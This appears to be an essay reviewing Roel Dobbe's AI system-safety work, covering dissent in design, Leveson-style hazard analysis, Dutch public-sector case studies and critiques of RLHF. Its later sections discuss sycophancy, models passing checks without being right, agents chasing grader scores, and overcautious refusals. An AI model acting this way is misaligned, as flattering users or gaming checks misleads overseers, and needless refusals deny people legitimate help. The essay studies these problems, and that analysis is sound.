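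Ontic incomparabilists think that even complete knowledge of the universe would not reveal a number, because the world has no such boundary. The AI counterpart is the belief that no scheme can capture everyone's values, which often leads people to refuse a system outright. Refusal can stop a harmful system, but the authors doubt that refusal alone can produce a fairer one.

Semantic indeterminists hold that how many grains make a heap depends on how a community uses the word "heap". The authors place the many statistical definitions of fairness under this view. Companies use these definitions to win trust, even though people outside the field may mean something else by "fair".

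The links between philosophy and practice are rather loose. In 2019 Dobbe and colleagues quoted Mark Zuckerberg's hope for a "fundamental mathematical law" of social relationships as an example of semantic indeterminacy. In 2021 they used the same quotation to illustrate epistemicism, which it fits much better.

Their own proposal combines preference learning, refusal and fairness measures with dissent, which they define as feedback that falls outside earlier inputs and challenges the agreement behind a system. They take this from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who regards dissent as the way democracies find out that a law is not working. Developers would have to make room for it at four points:

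- When they decide what the system is for, they have to include enough people for the result to be legitimate, but still reach a decision.
- When they choose what the model represents, they may leave out something people care about, or classify people in ways they reject.
- When they train and test the system, they have to check both that it meets its specification (verification) and that it works in its real setting (validation). The paper's short definitions of these two terms are partly swapped.
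- When they put it into use, people need "exit", a way to leave, and "voice", a way to demand changes. The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman.

The authors' examples of exit and voice are the weakest part. Their example of exit is letting vulnerable groups opt out of a public facial recognition system, but a street camera scans everyone who walks past. Their example of voice is a standard agreement that contractors must pass on to anyone whose data they use, which would inform people but not give them a way to reply.

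The more serious difficulty is that deliberation has to end, because a designer must eventually choose an objective. Until then the old arrangement continues, which suits whoever benefits from it. If every new objection reopens the decision, the last person to object has a veto. Otherwise somebody has to decide which objections count, and the paper has no rule for that.

The paper offers partial answers. It says developers should settle in advance only the disagreements that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for the people involved to work out. That leaves fewer disagreements to settle in advance, but Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about what successful operation meant. The paper also argues for keeping the option of not building the system if no consensus emerges. Not building is a default, but it isn't neutral. If a benefits office takes months to process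 claims by hand, cancelling a faster system also harms people.

Their best reply is that no decision has to be final. They quote the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who wrote that social problems are only ever "re-solved", and they draw development as a cycle that returns to its first decisions. A designer can then choose an objective now if people can force a review later. This would be a feedback loop like a thermostat's, except that a thermostat has a fixed setting, and here people disagree about the setting. Each review would still need a deadline and a voting rule, or an authority with the power to decide. The authors want democratic oversight that "has the teeth" to respond to hazards, but leave its design to later work.

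## System safety at Delft and the dispute over technical AI safety

After he returned to Delft, Dobbe turned to system safety for a more practical form of oversight. Engineers have used system safety for decades on aircraft, spacecraft and software. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is one of the field's pioneers. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI.

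### Hazards and constraints

Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. A train moving with a door open is in a hazardous state even if no passenger is near the door. Engineers can rule this out with a constraint, by building the train so that it cannot move until every door is shut, and they can do so without knowing how often passengers lean on doors.

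Dobbe distrusts safety arguments that rely on probability alone. Developers usually train a model to make its errors rare or small on average, and a single score can hide a dangerous situation among many harmless ones. He wants designers to write down the dangerous states and add protection outside the model, such as a fail-safe that takes over when the model goes wrong.

Parts that work as designed can still combine to cause an accident. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the car's control system to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The design also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Better vision software might have prevented the crash, but Dobbe points out that another option is to allow Autopilot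 only where its mistakes cannot be dangerous.

Two of the lessons are about blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, most press coverage focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. The Board also named her inattention as the probable cause, but it criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers weakly and doing too little about complacency, a known problem when people supervise automation. Leveson argues that changing the operator's environment prevents more errors than blaming the operator. Blame also makes people less willing to report problems.

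Another lesson is that systems drift towards higher risk, especially when an organisation is trying to save money. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to catch the drift early. But knowing these methods is not enough to prevent accidents. Boeing, in an industry known for its safety culture, bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automatic controls, and two of the aircraft crashed.

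Control theory links system safety to Dobbe's earlier training. The person or machine that controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a model of how it works. The thermostat in the hallway has a goal and can turn on the heating, but it can't observe the cold flat.

Dobbe applies these conditions to the false accusations in the childcare benefits scandal, which affected more than 26,000 families. In his analysis, the system used illegitimate data, contained no model of what a false accusation does to a family and had no safeguard against making one. He argues that the designers could have set a constraint against unjustified accusations if they had included the families' finances and health in their model of the process.

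That would have happened only if someone had counted a false accusation as an accident. A tax authority under pressure to catch fraud could do the same analysis carefully and list only one loss, the money it pays to fraudsters. Choosing which losses to count is therefore the same political problem Dobbe had worked on in "Hard Choices". He acknowledges that these methods "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and wants vulnerable people to have a say in the design. He also warns that AI's flexibility makes it hard to write a good process model. In some cases the analysis may show that an organisation shouldn't use AI at all.

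### A hazard analysis, step by step

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to three AI systems. One was a Dutch model meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it. The model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, and a doctor makes the final decision.

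STPA begins with the losses people want to avoid. For the sepsis alert, these were a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy. The analysts then list hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a wrong diagnosis, and draw the system boundary around the parts someone can control.

Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For the sepsis alert, they had to ask whether doctors may ignore it. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alert, the software partly controls them.

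In the third step, the analysts look for actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. A false alarm could lead a doctor to a bad decision. Problems can also start much earlier, if the team preparing the data includes clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then do well in tests but be useless as an early warning, because it would rely on a doctor already suspecting sepsis.

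Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For instance, a doctor who doesn't understand why the alarm went off may order the wrong laboratory test. The analysts turn these scenarios into safety requirements, and tracing the harm back to its causes shows who could prevent it.

The other two systems were a program that learns to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas without a person approving each one, and the image generators that some artists use for storyboards. For the image generators, the losses included creativity and diversity. The analysis also found that model developers often use data sets collected by another group, with no channel for reporting problems to that group. In another scenario, the analyst responsible for safety requirements didn't have enough time to review the data before the launch.

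Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA needs only a few changes for AI, mainly a broader idea of what counts as a loss. They wrote a guideline for people without training in system safety, and four graduate students tested a draft.

Testing the finished model would not reveal a problem like the missing channel between the two groups. But the study doesn't compare STPA with another method on the same systems, so it can't show how many extra hazards STPA finds. It also doesn't measure whether the analysis made any of the systems safer. The authors acknowledge that the method takes time and expertise, that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that diagrams of control and feedback capture collaboration poorly.

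### Fieldwork in Dutch public agencies

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who use or supervise machine learning in government. The interviewees described risks from complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and complex systems. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because one organisation misread another's data. The researchers identified four gaps: no interviewee raised explicit safety goals, the design of the wider system, a formal structure of safety controls or the drift towards higher risk. Because the interviewers asked broadly about "the risks", these omissions are weak evidence that the professionals neglect these subjects in their work.

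De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, studied what gets lost when an organisation describes its needs to a software supplier. A misabstraction is a simplified description that omits something important about the place where people will use the system. They examined a tender from the Dutch employee insurance agency for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The documents covered privacy in detail but set no minimum quality for the matches and did not mention discrimination law or a way for jobseekers to complain. The researchers concede that the agency may well have a complaints procedure elsewhere, and they studied the specification rather than a working system. Still, a supplier could meet every requirement and deliver software that gives some groups worse matches.

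### The response to the International AI Safety Report

In late January 2025, 96 experts chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe published his response on 5 February, just before a summit on AI in Paris. He welcomed the report's acknowledgment that technical methods have serious limits, but argued that its definitions made it hard to see why.

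The report's glossary has no entry for "AI system". It defines a "system" as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, and "safety" mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that the definition of a system leaves out the user, as well as remedies such as staff training, work protocols and bans. He does see room for a broader view in the definition of safety, since it mentions nefarious uses and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and neither depends on the output alone.

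His main criticism is that the authors confuse safety with reliability. Following Leveson, he argues that high reliability is not enough for safety. His example is accurate facial recognition used by someone who wants to marginalise a group, who can do more harm the better the software works. This is a case of misuse, which the report covers under another heading. The Tesla crash is closer to what Leveson means by an accident.

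He also argues that high reliability is not necessary for safety. Weather models often make wrong predictions, but flying is still safe because crews get live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. This is a good argument against demanding a perfect model, but a system can tolerate an unreliable part only if other parts, here the instruments and pilots, are reliable enough to catch its errors.

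Dobbe also dislikes calling the results of malfunctions "unintended harm". Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a fault in a model. Once developers know how a model tends to fail in use, the harm is foreseeable, and he thinks the people who build and deploy the system should be responsible for preventing it.

His argument against general-purpose AI relies on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or summarise medical records, so it is very hard to specify what the model must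 never do.

Dobbe concludes in a heading that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but the text under it is more cautious. Asked whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes", and he recommends simpler models for many safety-critical settings.

The cautious version follows from Dobbe's argument better than the slogan does. If safety belongs to the whole system, a general-purpose model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and a hospital might still build a safe system around one. Aircraft also contain general-purpose computer chips. Dobbe could fairly reply that a chip has a precise specification and a language model does not, but then the problem is the missing specification rather than generality.

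Dobbe does not discuss extinction in the response. He mentions loss of control only when he lists the malfunctions in the report, and says he would rather ask how the report's risks were chosen than discuss them one by one. The response therefore does not show whether he accepts or rejects extinction risk.

### Human feedback and "safety washing"

In the response, Dobbe criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Companies often describe the aim as making the model helpful, harmless and honest.

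Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that this improves models but is far from enough to make them safe. Dobbe is one of the seven authors and had the main responsibility for the passages on the curse of flexibility and on what AI safety should become. The paper has no experiments of its own, and relies on earlier research to show several problems:

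- The three aims are vague. In one influential project, the researchers let the paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.
- The aims conflict. A model that is too cautious may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.
- Raters judge answers outside the setting where someone will use them, so they may miss harms that arise only there.
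- Raters, and the models trained on their preferences, can favour an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. This is known as sycophancy.

Sycophancy is the most damaging of these for the technique, because the training itself can reward it. The paper also argues that people disagree about values, but that objection applies just as much to a law or a hospital protocol. It responds that democratic institutions have procedures for settling such disagreements, while a company choosing raters does not.

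Dobbe accepts some technical work. In his part of the paper, he approves of a newer method that shows raters a simulation of an answer's later consequences before they judge the answer. He also wants the field to favour smaller models with limited purposes, since developers can write proper requirements for them.

In the same passage he objects to policies that treat "frontier models" as having inherently dangerous capabilities. He thinks the label makes flawed products seem normal, spreads their hazards and encourages "safety washing". He cites his own 2023 article, *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit*, about the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The 2025 passage gives no example of safety washing by a company or government, so it is more useful as a warning about the label than as evidence of anyone's motives.

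### Support and objections

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar case, drawing on disasters such as the Challenger explosion. They cite Dobbe's response to support their claim that much technical AI safety work confuses safety with better functioning and pushes responsibility onto front-line developers and users. They also reject the idea of existential risk "from AI", but that is their own position. They are more moderate than Dobbe on reliability, calling good results on model tests "necessary for responsible design" but not enough to establish safety.

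The case for testing the model is stronger when it is an agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent may have tendencies that stay the same across settings, and sycophancy seems to be one. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues link it to training on human preferences, and a model keeps what it learned in training in whichever workplace uses it.

This is a problem for the argument from weather forecasts. A model that has learned to please its raters might produce work that passes a hospital's checks without being right, whereas a storm does not change to suit the pilot's instruments. This is an extrapolation, because the evidence on sycophancy comes from answers to questions. Still, the hospital's managers would have had no part in creating such a tendency and could easily miss it.

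Dobbe could answer that training is part of the system too. The raters' scores are like the thermostat's sensor above the radiator, because the model learns to get high scores instead of serving the purpose behind them. Rismani and colleagues included model development in their analysis, but they also admit that developers cannot control what a model learns and sometimes do not understand it. This limits how well an analyst can draw a boundary around the model. A diagram might help an analyst decide where to look for sycophancy, but someone still has to test the model to measure how strong it is.

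Testing the model alone, however, would miss failures in the organisation around it. One Dutch official interviewed by Delfos and colleagues saw a hazard in overlapping responsibilities, because each person responsible may assume that "it will probably be all right".

Naming a safety lead reliably helped the AI teams, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, while group chats and mutual criticism did not. Both of the measures that helped are organisational ones of the kind Leveson recommends, and testing each agent alone would not have shown that they were needed. But an agent that acts mainly to get a high score from its grader may not be much use as a safety lead, so the team's designer also needs to know about the agent's tendencies.

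Concern about loss of control is also compatible with system safety. The *International AI Safety Report* lists loss of control as a risk and recommends system safety, with a definition close to Leveson's, although Dobbe complains that the executive summary omits the recommendation. Rismani and colleagues suggest that their control diagrams could help identify agents that nobody can adequately control. None of their three cases involved such an agent, so they have not yet tried the method where this dispute matters most.
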